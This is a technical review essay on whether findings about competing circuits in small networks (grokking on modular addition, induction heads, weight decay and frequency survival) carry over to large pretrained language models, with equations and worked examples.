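# Whether toy-model findings on circuit competition transfer to large pretrained models

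## What is circuit competition, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

During training, a neural network often contains more than one internal mechanism, or circuit, that can produce the same correct output. Circuit competition occurs when strengthening one of these circuits weakens another or slows its growth. Researchers have observed this in networks small enough to analyze in detail. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a network that has 3,216 adjustable numbers and learns one task, addition on a clock face with 67 hours. Large language models have billions of such numbers or more and learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody has fully explained the mechanisms inside them. A finding about the small networks may therefore not hold for the large ones.

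The question matters partly because some arguments about mesa-optimizers (trained models, or parts of them, that themselves search for outputs scoring well on some objective) assume that a better circuit takes over once it exists. If large models instead keep rival circuits side by side, those arguments rely on a false assumption.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A language model is a network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that might come next. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: if token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

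$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. The loss measures how bad each prediction is. It equals $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$, which is zero when the model gives the correct token probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Gradient descent computes which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, then moves all the parameters a small step that way. Training repeats this step many times.

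Training recipes commonly add weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{prediction}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all parameters, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is its overall size (the square root of the sum of squares, known as the parameter norm) and $\alpha$ sets how heavily size counts. A parameter that does nothing for the predictions therefore drifts towards zero.

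Most language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. The model keeps a running record for each token in the text, and each layer reads these records and adds to them. Attention heads move information between tokens. At a given token, a head assigns a weight to each earlier token and copies information mainly from those with the highest weights. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then process each token's record separately.

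Researchers can track a model's mechanisms using checkpoints and ablation. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, and comparing checkpoints shows when a mechanism grew or shrank. Ablation means switching off a component to see what the model does without it.

### Circuits and the induction head

A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Easing Optimization Paths* (Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes, 2025) describes a circuit as a pathway from some inputs to an output, and acknowledges that its boundaries are somewhat subjective because circuits contain smaller circuits. The number of competing circuits in a model therefore depends on how those boundaries are drawn.

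Researchers usually justify the lines by ablation. For example, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) first cut the connections between components one at a time to see which mattered. It then ran the model with only the important connections, adding or removing one more at a time to check that the set was sufficient and necessary. This worked well for some of the models, but for others the stripped-down version performed poorly, and putting connections back helped only a little.

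The best-known circuit in language models is a pair of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The later of the two is called the induction head, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied it across 34 transformers. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer adds to the record of each token which token came just before it, so the record of "sat" now includes "came after *cat*". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token whose record includes "came after *cat*", which is "sat", and raises the logit of "sat". The circuit needs at least two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, "sat" and the second "cat" have nothing in common until the early head adds "came after *cat*" to the record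 of "sat".

An induction head works on any pair of tokens, including random ones, so Olsson and colleagues test for it with a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's logit. In small models, ablating such heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. In large models, the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational. So even for the circuit that researchers understand best, extending the finding to large models relied partly on their resemblance to small ones.

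An induction head can compete with a circuit that has memorised common word pairs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the name "Alan", which in computer science books is often followed by "Turing" but sometimes by "Baker". The memorising circuit predicts "Turing" after every "Alan", while an induction head predicts whichever surname followed "Alan" earlier in the same document. In a document about Turing, the two circuits are rivals because they produce the same behaviour by different routes.

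### What circuits compete for

"Competition" is a figure of speech. Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the loss, but the growth of one circuit can change another circuit's gradient in at least three ways.

Circuits can compete over parameter size. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small parameters. Suppose two circuits can each raise the correct logit by the same amount, but the first needs a parameter norm of 10 and the second needs 5. Weight decay penalises the square of the norm, so the first circuit's penalty is four times as large. Gradient descent can lower the total penalty without changing the predictions by shrinking the first circuit and strengthening the second, and it can keep doing this long after the model gets every training example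 right. This is their explanation of grokking, a jump in accuracy on new inputs long after the model has fitted the training examples. Varma and colleagues concede that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, and suspect that some other effect then favours the efficient circuit.

Circuits also compete for the remaining error, the part of the training loss not yet removed. When the loss is $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$, its gradient with respect to the correct logit is $p_{\text{correct}} - 1$. If no circuit has learned the example and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the size of this gradient is 0.5. Once some circuit has raised the probability to 0.99, the size is 0.01, so a second circuit that would have helped on the same example gets almost no gradient from it. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. A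 later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), demonstrates it with points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the two classes, the network ignored vertical position, which it had used before.

Musat and colleagues work out the size of the effect for a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, in which the memorised pairing forms first. Let $f_r$ be the share of cases that involve rare tokens, for which the model has no pairing to memorise. Let $f_v$ be the share of the common-token cases where the context departs from the usual pairing (the "Baker" cases). Once the memorising circuit is in place, the gradient that builds the induction head is its normal value multiplied by approximately

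$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v.$$

If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head gets about a fifth of the push it would otherwise get. The formula becomes exact only when the memorising circuit is fully formed and the vocabulary is very large. It describes the slow growth of a circuit that forms late, and doesn't cover the shrinking of an established circuit that weight decay can cause. The factor reaches zero only if the data contain no rare tokens and no unusual pairings. Ordinary text contains many of both, so this kind of starvation probably delays an induction head in a real language model without preventing it.

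We can tell growth driven by error from growth driven by efficiency by whether the parameter norm rises or falls. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers of different widths on 3,000 examples of clock-face addition. A model of width 8 was too small to memorise them all. The remaining error drove the growth of a circuit that computes the answers by a general rule, and the parameter norm rose. A model of width 64 memorised all the examples first and switched to the general rule later, and its parameter norm fell during the switch.

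Third, circuits can compete for the components themselves. An attention head has one attention pattern for a given input, so it cannot serve two circuits that need different patterns. Musat and colleagues trained transformers with three layers and a single head in each. These models can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. A circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs the layer-2 head to do the searching, while a circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs the same head to record the previous token. The starting values of the parameters decided which circuit formed. When two circuits put conflicting demands on a layer, a small change in those values could flip the result from one to the other. The boundary was much less sharp between the two circuits that start in layer 1, since both need the layer-1 head to record the previous token. Competing circuits that share parts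 can even help each other form. In a model with thousands of heads, competing circuits have more room to use separate heads, which is a reason to expect this kind of competition to weaken with size.

Circuits may also compete over other things. Varma and colleagues mention interference between circuits and the limited capacity of the channels through which layers pass information, but their theory covers neither.

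### One winner or several circuits side by side

Competition can end in winner-take-all, where one circuit supplies nearly all of a behaviour, or in coexistence, where several circuits for the same behaviour each keep a measurable share of the output.

Measuring each circuit's share requires inputs on which the competing circuits disagree. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, built such inputs for a two-layer transformer that learns to label handwritten characters. Each input shows two labelled characters, followed by a third that the model must label and that belongs to the same class as one of them. The model can copy the label from the matching example, or it can recall the character's label from training and pick it from the two shown. In the test, the researchers swapped the two labels. A model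 then scores 1 if it relies only on the examples and 0 if it relies only on recall, and a score in between indicates a mixture.

Their model relied first on the examples and at the end on recall, but both strategies were present from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences. A researcher who had only a checkpoint from the middle of that stretch would have reported coexistence. This is a problem for studying large models, because developers generally stop training when the budget runs out, whether or not the circuits have settled. Two circuits found side by side in a finished language model may coexist stably, or one may still have been replacing the other when training stopped.

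The survival of an attention head does not prove that its old circuit survived. When Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the model's behaviour hardly changed after the initial phase of learning. The second strategy had reused the heads that served the first, and the change had happened in the first layer. Ablation can also mislead, because other components partly make up for the missing one (self-repair), which makes the circuit look less important than it was.

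### Three claims about transfer

To say that circuit competition "transfers" to large pretrained models can mean three things, each stronger than the one before.

1. *The existence claim.* Rival circuits for one behaviour arise in large models.
2. *The shift claim.* Training moves strength between these circuits according to some property that researchers can measure, such as efficiency.
3. *The single-winner claim.* The shift ends with one circuit supplying nearly all of the behaviour.

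Each claim needs different evidence. Ablations on a single finished model can support the existence claim if they separate two computations that produce the same output. The shift claim requires a series of checkpoints and a measure of the property that doesn't depend on which circuit grew. If "the more efficient circuit" only means "the one that grew", the claim is true by definition. The single-winner claim also requires evidence that the competing circuits have faded and that further training would not bring them back.

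The fact that one circuit wins doesn't show that it was the better one. In the three-layer models of Musat and colleagues, all three candidate circuits would have solved the task, and which one won depended on the random starting values. The single-winner claim here includes the shift claim, so the only remaining circuit must be the one that the measured property favours. The arguments about learned optimizers need this stronger version.

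The small-model papers make only cautious claims about transfer. Huang and colleagues compare pretraining to learning many tasks at once, some by rule and some by rote, but list their exclusive reliance on algorithmic tasks as a limitation. Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and speed of learning to remain useful ideas in realistic settings. But they note that language modelling draws on many families of circuits (for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on), probably with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, and that efficiency is harder to define when no single circuit gets all the training data right. Their explanation of the sudden switch in small models relies on two clusters of circuits, one quick to form and inefficient, the other slow to form and efficient, with nothing in between. If a large model has circuits across the range between those extremes, the shift claim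 could still hold without a sharp switch.

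## What did the experiments on small models find?

Researchers have studied circuit competition most closely in modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, so a small network can either memorise the ones in its training set or learn a rule that covers them all.

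### How a small transformer adds

For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of these sums. It soon got every training example right, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) before rising to nearly 100%. They then worked out from the parameters how the trained network gets its answers.

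The network first turns each number into a position on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called a frequency, the number $a$ gets the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding 113 to $a$ turns the angle through $k$ full circles and brings it back to the same place, so the circle takes care of the remainder. Write $\phi$ for $w_k a$ and $\psi$ for $w_k b$. The attention and MLP layers add these two angles using a standard identity,

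$$\cos(\phi+\psi) = \cos\phi\,\cos\psi - \sin\phi\,\sin\psi,$$

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, the network compares the result with every possible answer $c$. The logit for $c$ is approximately

$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on frequency $k$. When $c$ is correct, every cosine equals 1, its highest possible value.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For an answer that is off by 8, the cosine at frequency 14 is 0.998, nearly as high as for the correct answer. At frequency 35 it is −0.990, so adding the two cosines gives that answer a much lower score than the correct one. Four more networks with different random starting values learned the same method, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

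With five fitted weights, the formula accounts for 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits (113 possible answers for each of 12,769 sums). Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss a lot, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70%.

### The circuit grows before accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for the circuit at earlier checkpoints using two modified versions of the loss. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the logits, so it falls as the generalising circuit gets better. Excluded loss removes only those frequencies and is measured on the training examples, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorisation.

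By epoch 1,400 the network had memorised the training set. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was moving to the trigonometric circuit on examples it already got right. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the parameters also fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues interpret this last stage as a cleanup, in which weight decay removes what is left of the memorising circuit.

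The delay makes sense if the memorising circuit gives confident wrong answers on new sums, because those answers have to fade even if the generalising circuit is already strong. Varma and colleagues saw a similar gap in a run of their own. On training examples, the generalising circuit began contributing more to the correct logit than the memorising circuit at about step 1,500, but test loss didn't start falling until step 3,500. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both circuits' logits grew while the parameter norm fell, so early gains in one circuit weren't matched by equal losses in the other.

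Here one working circuit replaces another, but this depends on scarce data. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the sums, the network generalised immediately, and with 10% or 20% it hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. They also trained a network to add five-digit numbers, using fresh random sums at every step. Training and test loss fell together, with no grokking. A network that almost never trains on the same example twice has little chance to build a memorising circuit first. When they limited the training set to 700 sums, the network grokked.

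Repeating this in a larger model is also difficult in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, notes that researchers usually derive measures like these from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had to understand the final circuit before they could track how it formed, and even then they could not predict when accuracy would jump.

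### Dataset size changes which circuit is cheaper

Varma and colleagues propose that the generalising circuit wins during grokking under three conditions. The task must allow both a generalising and a memorising circuit, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and it must be slower to learn. They tested this in a simulation with one lookup table for each circuit, where gradient descent could adjust only the weight given to each table. The simulation showed grokking when all three conditions held. When they made the generalising table less efficient than the memorising one, its weight never grew. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss.

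The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but Varma and colleagues set the difference in efficiency by hand. They argue that in a real network this difference comes from the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every new example, so it needs larger parameters to keep its logits equally high. A circuit that follows the rule already gets new examples right and needs no change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which the memorising circuit needs smaller parameters to produce the same logits and above which the rule-following circuit does.

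To check this, they needed networks with only one of the two circuits. They trained the memorising-only networks on sums with random answers, so that there was no rule to find. For the generalising-only networks, they trained on large datasets and kept those networks in which the trigonometric pattern accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then varied dataset size and weight decay strength, and compared parameter norm with the correct logit. The norm needed for a given logit grew with dataset size in the memorising networks and, as predicted, stayed the same in the generalising ones. Results for both kinds varied a lot with the random starting values, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

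The theory also predicts that a network will go back to memorising if its training set becomes small enough, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. Accuracy on the removed sums fell, to nearly zero for the smallest subsets, while accuracy on the remaining ones stayed at 100%. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. This fits the theory, in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit but doesn't affect which circuit that is. On nine other tasks, accuracy also fell in many cases, often to nearly zero.

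Ungrokking is hard to explain without circuit efficiency. The generalising circuit was already in place, and the network already got every remaining example right, so there was little error to drive new learning. The generalising circuit still weakened once memorising became more efficient. With the smallest subsets, the memorising circuit replaces it, which is the reverse of grokking.

### Networks that keep both circuits

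Near the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage. Varma and colleagues reasoned that training might then pick one circuit or settle on a mixture, and their mathematical model allows both. To see which happens, they trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six showed clear semi-grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after memorisation but stops well short of 100%. One of their examples reached 83% test accuracy.

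Six in 200 is a small share, and some of those mixtures may have been temporary. Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 sums, test accuracy reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent had found a more efficient version of the generalising circuit, and that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalised fully with more training.

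An appendix to the same paper contains better evidence for mixtures. Varma and colleagues took networks at the end of ungrokking and split the correct logit into the part that follows the trigonometric pattern and the rest, which they attributed to memorisation. Among networks with a similar parameter norm, the ratio of the first part to the second rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude as dataset size increased. With a range that wide, one circuit must supply nearly all of the logit in some networks. Others use both circuits, in proportions set by dataset size, so the outcome isn't cleanly winner-take-all.

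Accuracy can make such a gradual change look abrupt, since it depends only on which logit is highest. When the two circuits are nearly balanced, a small change in their ratio can flip many answers at once.

The split between the two circuits is rough because both raise the correct logit on training examples, so some of the memorising circuit's contribution can end up in the trigonometric part. Varma and colleagues therefore expect their measure to overstate the generalising circuit. The smooth curve also compares separate networks at the end of training, so it doesn't show how fast a single network reaches its final state.

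The result of training also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks trained from scratch needed about 2,000 sums to reach roughly 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already generalised needed only 800 to 1,000 to keep that accuracy. If efficiency alone determined the result, the two numbers should match. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits gradient descent finds.

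### A few neurons take over

As with modular addition, one group of components displaces another in a network trained on sparse parity, the task Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) studied in *A Tale of Two Circuits*. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three from the examples. It had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples with weight decay. It first fitted the training examples while its test accuracy stayed at chance, and later its test accuracy jumped to 100%.

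To see which neurons mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights first, continuing as long as the network's predictions stayed the same. Before the jump, they could remove few neurons without changing any predictions. After it, six neurons were enough to preserve the predictions in three of the five runs, and eight in the other two. These neurons had been about as large as the rest until shortly before the jump, when they grew rapidly and the others shrank. They also came to reproduce the whole network's test predictions on their own, while the remaining neurons got worse at doing so.

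The small group of neurons replaces the large one and then dominates, which makes this the closest of these results to winner-take-all. The evidence that the two groups compete is weaker than the evidence that one replaces the other. Weight decay shrinks any neuron that is no longer needed for the predictions, so the timing alone doesn't show that the small group's growth caused the large group's decline. Merrill and colleagues tracked both groups through training but did not, for example, suppress the small group to see whether the large one would remain.

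Training favoured a compact circuit over a larger one, but the winning circuit wasn't the smallest possible. Merrill and colleagues describe a network that computes the product of three inputs with only four neurons, and none of their training runs produced it.

The losing circuit sometimes did more than memorise its training examples. In a separate experiment with two-layer transformers, Merrill and colleagues found that a network learning modular addition did better than chance on new sums well before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of new sums it could answer by swapping the two numbers in a memorised sum, such as answering 5 + 3 from 3 + 5. A network learning modular division, where the order matters, had almost no success on new examples before grokking. Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of memorisation in networks trained on random answers, which lack this symmetry,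 so memorising real sums may be more efficient than their measurements suggest.

### Several frequencies survive together

The trigonometric circuit can be divided into smaller circuits, one for each frequency. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked which ones survive. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 instead of 113, which allows 29 different frequencies. The random starting values contained a faint trace of every frequency. After training, only three to five were strong, and the rest had shrunk to almost nothing.

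Frequencies that started stronger were more likely to survive. Across ten sets of starting values for the numbers' representations, each with 50 training runs, the correlation between initial strength and survival rate was 0.85. Ding and colleagues then changed the initial strength of a chosen frequency. It survived nearly every time when they made it much stronger than the others, and rarely when they made it much weaker. Frequencies that grew faster (or shrank more slowly) in the first few steps also survived more often. A simple classifier using initial strength and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy, but if three to five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency won't survive is right between 83% and 90% of the time. The direct intervention is much better evidence that initial strength matters.

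The frequencies follow the same rule, so which ones win depends partly on chance differences in their starting values. Efficiency may also matter. Varma and colleagues speculate that different sets of frequencies have different efficiencies, which would help explain why their generalising networks varied so much.

Whether this counts as a single winner depends on what we count as one circuit. The trigonometric method as a whole dominates, but if each frequency is its own circuit, a few of them eliminate the rest and then coexist. Ding and colleagues never got a network to settle on just one frequency. When they started a network with only its strongest frequency, it revived others and ended up with four. Two well-chosen frequencies were enough to solve the task, but without intervention, networks almost always kept at least three.

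Ding and colleagues also modelled how the frequencies affect each other. If $x_i$ is the strength of frequency $i$, they found that

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j + b_i$$

described the first 1,000 training steps well. A negative $a_{ij}$ means that frequency $i$ grows more slowly when frequency $j$ is strong, and a positive one means that it grows faster. They found pairs of both kinds. The equation summarises the curves but doesn't explain them, and a fitted coefficient doesn't prove that one frequency acts on another.

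More frequencies survived when Ding and colleagues used more parameters to represent each number, from 16 up to 128. This suggests that larger models will keep more circuits at once, but it is weak evidence about language models because even the largest of these networks was tiny and learned only one task. Fewer frequencies survived when weight decay was stronger. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise.

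### Grokking without weight decay

That last result fits the efficiency account, in which weight decay drives the competition. Nanda and colleagues likewise found no grokking in their transformer without weight decay or something similar. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked as a substitute at moderate settings, but a penalty on the absolute size of the parameters, instead of their squares, did not.

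Other experiments don't fit so well with an explanation based on weight decay. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) reports networks that learned modular addition without weight decay and eventually generalised perfectly, though the jump in test accuracy was no longer sharp. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) describes MLPs that grokked without weight decay and also concentrated on a few frequencies. The researchers call that comparison very superficial, but it suggests that a network can settle on a few frequencies without weight decay to remove the others.

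If weight decay alone drove generalisation, halving it should double the time to generalise. *Omnigrok* (2022) tested this relation on the transformer setup of Nanda and colleagues. With very low weight decay, the networks generalised sooner than the relation implies, perhaps because gradient descent is mildly biased towards simpler solutions. Such a bias would fit the other effect that Varma and colleagues suspect, with weight decay adding to it and speeding up the switch.

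More recent work treats weight decay as a setting with a limited useful range. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that weight decay acts as a threshold for forming the trigonometric pattern in two-layer networks. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) trained a small network on addition with 23 in place of 113, using 7,560 combinations of weight decay and learning rate (the size of each training step). Depending on the combination, the network memorised, grokked, fitted the training examples and then forgot them, or never fitted them. The paper's example of forgetting had about ten times the weight decay of its example of grokking, but their learning rates also differed.

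Incorrect training data can also cause a memorising circuit to persist. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* cites earlier studies in which networks trained with some wrong answers still learned the general rule, and in which generalising and memorising parts coexisted. A circuit that follows the rule can't produce the wrong answers, so the network has to store them separately to fit them. It would still need to do so even if the generalising circuit became more efficient.

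## When does competition end with a single winner?

In some of the small networks one circuit took over almost completely, while in others two circuits each kept a share. Weight decay explains part of the difference. It penalizes every parameter, and depending on how the penalty grows, the total is lower either when a behaviour is concentrated in one circuit or when it is spread over several. Circuits that remove the same error also compete during training, which can leave one much stronger than the others even without weight decay.

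### How weight decay divides the work

Varma and colleagues prove a result about the charge in Theorem D.4. The theorem applies to a network with several circuits that produce exactly the same logits on every training example. Circuit $i$ needs a parameter norm of $P_i$ to produce logits of a standard size, so a lower $P_i$ means a more efficient circuit. The circuits are fixed, and training only scales each one by a nonnegative weight $w_i$. The network's logits are the weighted sum of the circuits' logits.

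Turning a circuit up means enlarging its parameters. The number $\kappa$ (kappa) describes how strongly the logits respond: multiplying all of a circuit's parameters by $c$ multiplies its logits by $c^\kappa$. Varma and colleagues borrow this rule from a simple kind of MLP, one without added constants (biases) whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. There $\kappa$ is the number of layers, so doubling every parameter in a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight. Read backwards, the rule gives a circuit of weight $w_i$ a parameter norm of $w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i$. The quantity to minimise is then

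$$L(w) = L_{\text{train}}\Big(\sum_i w_i C_i\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{q}\sum_i \big(w_i^{1/\kappa}P_i\big)^q,$$

where $C_i$ stands for the logits of circuit $i$ and $q$ sets the type of penalty. Ordinary weight decay has $q = 2$. A penalty on the absolute size of the parameters has $q = 1$.

The weights that minimise this loss depend on how $\kappa$ compares with $q$:

- If $\kappa \ge q$, every circuit whose norm is above the lowest gets a weight of zero.
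- If $\kappa < q$, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to $P_i^{-q\kappa/(q-\kappa)}$.

The proof relies on the circuits being interchangeable on the training data. The training loss depends only on their total weight, so moving weight from one circuit to another changes only the penalty. For example, two circuits with norms 1 and 2 might share a total weight of 1 under ordinary weight decay. When $\kappa = 1$, each circuit's penalty grows as the square of its weight. The total penalty is 1 if the efficient circuit has all the weight, but moving a fifth of the weight to the other circuit lowers it to $0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.8$. When $\kappa = 4$, each circuit's penalty grows as the square root of its weight, and the same move raises the total penalty from 1 to about 2.7.

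Below the threshold of $\kappa = 2$, the first small increment of weight given to any circuit adds almost nothing to the penalty, and each further increment adds more. The total penalty is lowest when another increment would add the same amount for every circuit, so every circuit keeps some weight. Above the threshold, an increment adds less the larger a circuit already is, which Varma and colleagues call a "rich get richer" effect. At exactly $\kappa = 2$, each circuit has a fixed penalty per unit of weight, and the circuit with the lowest penalty gets all the weight.

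The table shows an efficient circuit's share of the logits under ordinary weight decay. The circuit has norm 1 and competes with either one rival of norm 2 or 100 such rivals.

| $\kappa$ | Weight compared with each rival | Share against one rival | Share against 100 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 4% |
| 1.2 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 7% |
| 1.8 | about 260,000 to 1 | over 99.99% | 99.96% |
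| 2 or more | all to none | 100% | 100% |

The row for 1.2 uses the values from Varma and colleagues' simulation of grokking. With these values, the memorising circuit still supplies a ninth of the logit at the optimum. If there are 100 rivals, the efficient circuit is still eight times as strong as each, but together they supply 93% of the output. A model with many redundant circuits could therefore consistently give the most weight to the most efficient one and still get most of its behaviour from the others.

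Small changes in $\kappa$ have large effects near the threshold. Varma and colleagues interpret the smooth balance of circuits in their one-layer transformers as the case $\kappa < q$, since every network kept a mixture. The ratio between the two circuits' logits varied by a factor of a million across dataset sizes. That would take a hundredfold change in the circuits' relative norms if $\kappa = 1.2$, but only slightly more than a twofold change if $\kappa = 1.8$. If the theorem describes those networks at all, $\kappa$ was probably not far below 2.

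The theorem identifies the lowest point of the loss, but training may not reach it, especially when $\kappa$ is above $q$. In that case, the penalty on a circuit that starts close to zero grows faster than the benefit, so weight decay pushes the circuit back down even if it is more efficient than the established one. The network can then end with the less efficient circuit as its single winner. This may explain why Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they penalised the absolute size of the parameters. That penalty has $q = 1$, so $\kappa$ is above $q$ in any network of the simple kind with two or more layers.

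### The race for the remaining error

Weight decay takes time to move strength between circuits. The circuits must first grow, which they do by removing error that competing circuits could also have removed. The deliberately simple model below shows how close this competition can come to producing a single winner without weight decay. Its numbers are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

Suppose the correct output has size 1 and the circuits' strengths add up, so the remaining error is $r = 1 - w_1 - w_2$. Let each circuit consist of two equal parameters in a row, with its strength equal to their product. The gradient on each parameter is then proportional to the other one, so a weak circuit grows slowly at first. (Varma and colleagues use the same device in their simulation to make the generalising circuit slow to learn.) Each strength follows

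$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2c\,r\,w,$$

where $c$ is a rate that depends on how strongly the training data push on that circuit.

Both circuits see the same $r$. If both start from strength $w_0$, it drops out when we compare them:

$$\frac{w_2}{w_0} = \left(\frac{w_1}{w_0}\right)^{c_2/c_1}.$$

If two circuits both start at a strength of one millionth, the leader grows about a millionfold before the error is gone and growth stops. In that time, a rival with half the leader's rate grows by the square root of a million, or a thousandfold, and stops at about 0.001. A rival with 0.9 of the leader's rate stops at about 0.2. A twofold difference in speed therefore comes very close to winner-take-all, while a 10% difference lets the two circuits coexist.

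The result also depends on the circuits' starting values. If both circuits start at 0.01 instead of one in a million, the faster one has less growing to do, so the one with half its rate ends near 0.1. If two circuits have the same rate, their ratio never changes.

Exact copies of a circuit therefore survive together, and training can create such copies. Odonnat and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which the input contains the same information twice, and a single gradient step strengthens both routes to the answer. In their small transformer, which had to add up the first five of eight tokens, early steps also strengthened attention to the three irrelevant tokens, probably because this helped to memorise particular batches. Over many steps, the connections that helped on every example came to dominate and the others weakened. Training thus removed circuits that worked only on some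 examples, but competition alone wouldn't remove a duplicate that always works.

Without weight decay, a circuit that loses this race stops growing once no error remains, but it does not shrink. This fits what Ding and colleagues saw in their addition networks, where every frequency survived once they turned weight decay off.

The rival can still reach full size after the leader finishes if it also serves examples that the leader cannot solve. Suppose a tenth of the push on the half-speed rival comes from such examples. When the leader finishes, the rival is again at about 0.001, but it keeps growing exponentially at a tenth of its earlier rate because that tenth of the push remains. It reaches full size after roughly ten times as long as the leader took. Until then, a checkpoint would show one dominant circuit and a negligible rival.

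Whether the leading circuit survives then depends on the loss. With squared error, the two circuits together overshoot on the examples they share, and gradient descent slowly shrinks the leader until only the more widely useful circuit remains. The loss used for language models doesn't penalise a correct logit for being too high on an example with only one right answer, so both circuits could remain unless weight decay removes one.

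### Shared pathways win the race

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derive a race of this kind from the structure of a network. They study networks of linear parts, with gates that turn parts on or off for each input. The gradient for any part is a sum over the pathways that run through it. Each term contains the error that remains after every pathway to that output has contributed. A part that belongs to many pathways has many terms in its gradient and learns faster.

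The main example is a routing task with $M$ input types and $M$ output types, giving $M^2$ tasks. A network could build a separate pathway for each task or send several tasks through shared middle layers. If $P$ tasks share a pathway, its outer layers learn at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{P}$ and its middle layer at a rate proportional to $P$. With ten input types and ten output types, a pathway shared by all 100 tasks learns 10 times faster in its outer layers and 100 times faster in its middle layer than a pathway for a single task. When both kinds of pathway exist in one network, the shared one removes the error first and dominates.

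The advantage of shared pathways shrinks when the training data leave out many tasks. In simulations, shared pathways won reliably only once the network trained on about 40% of the possible pairs of input and output. The network then also handled pairs it had never seen. Saxe and colleagues found about the same threshold with rotated and scrambled versions of two standard datasets of small images, using up to 10,000 tasks.

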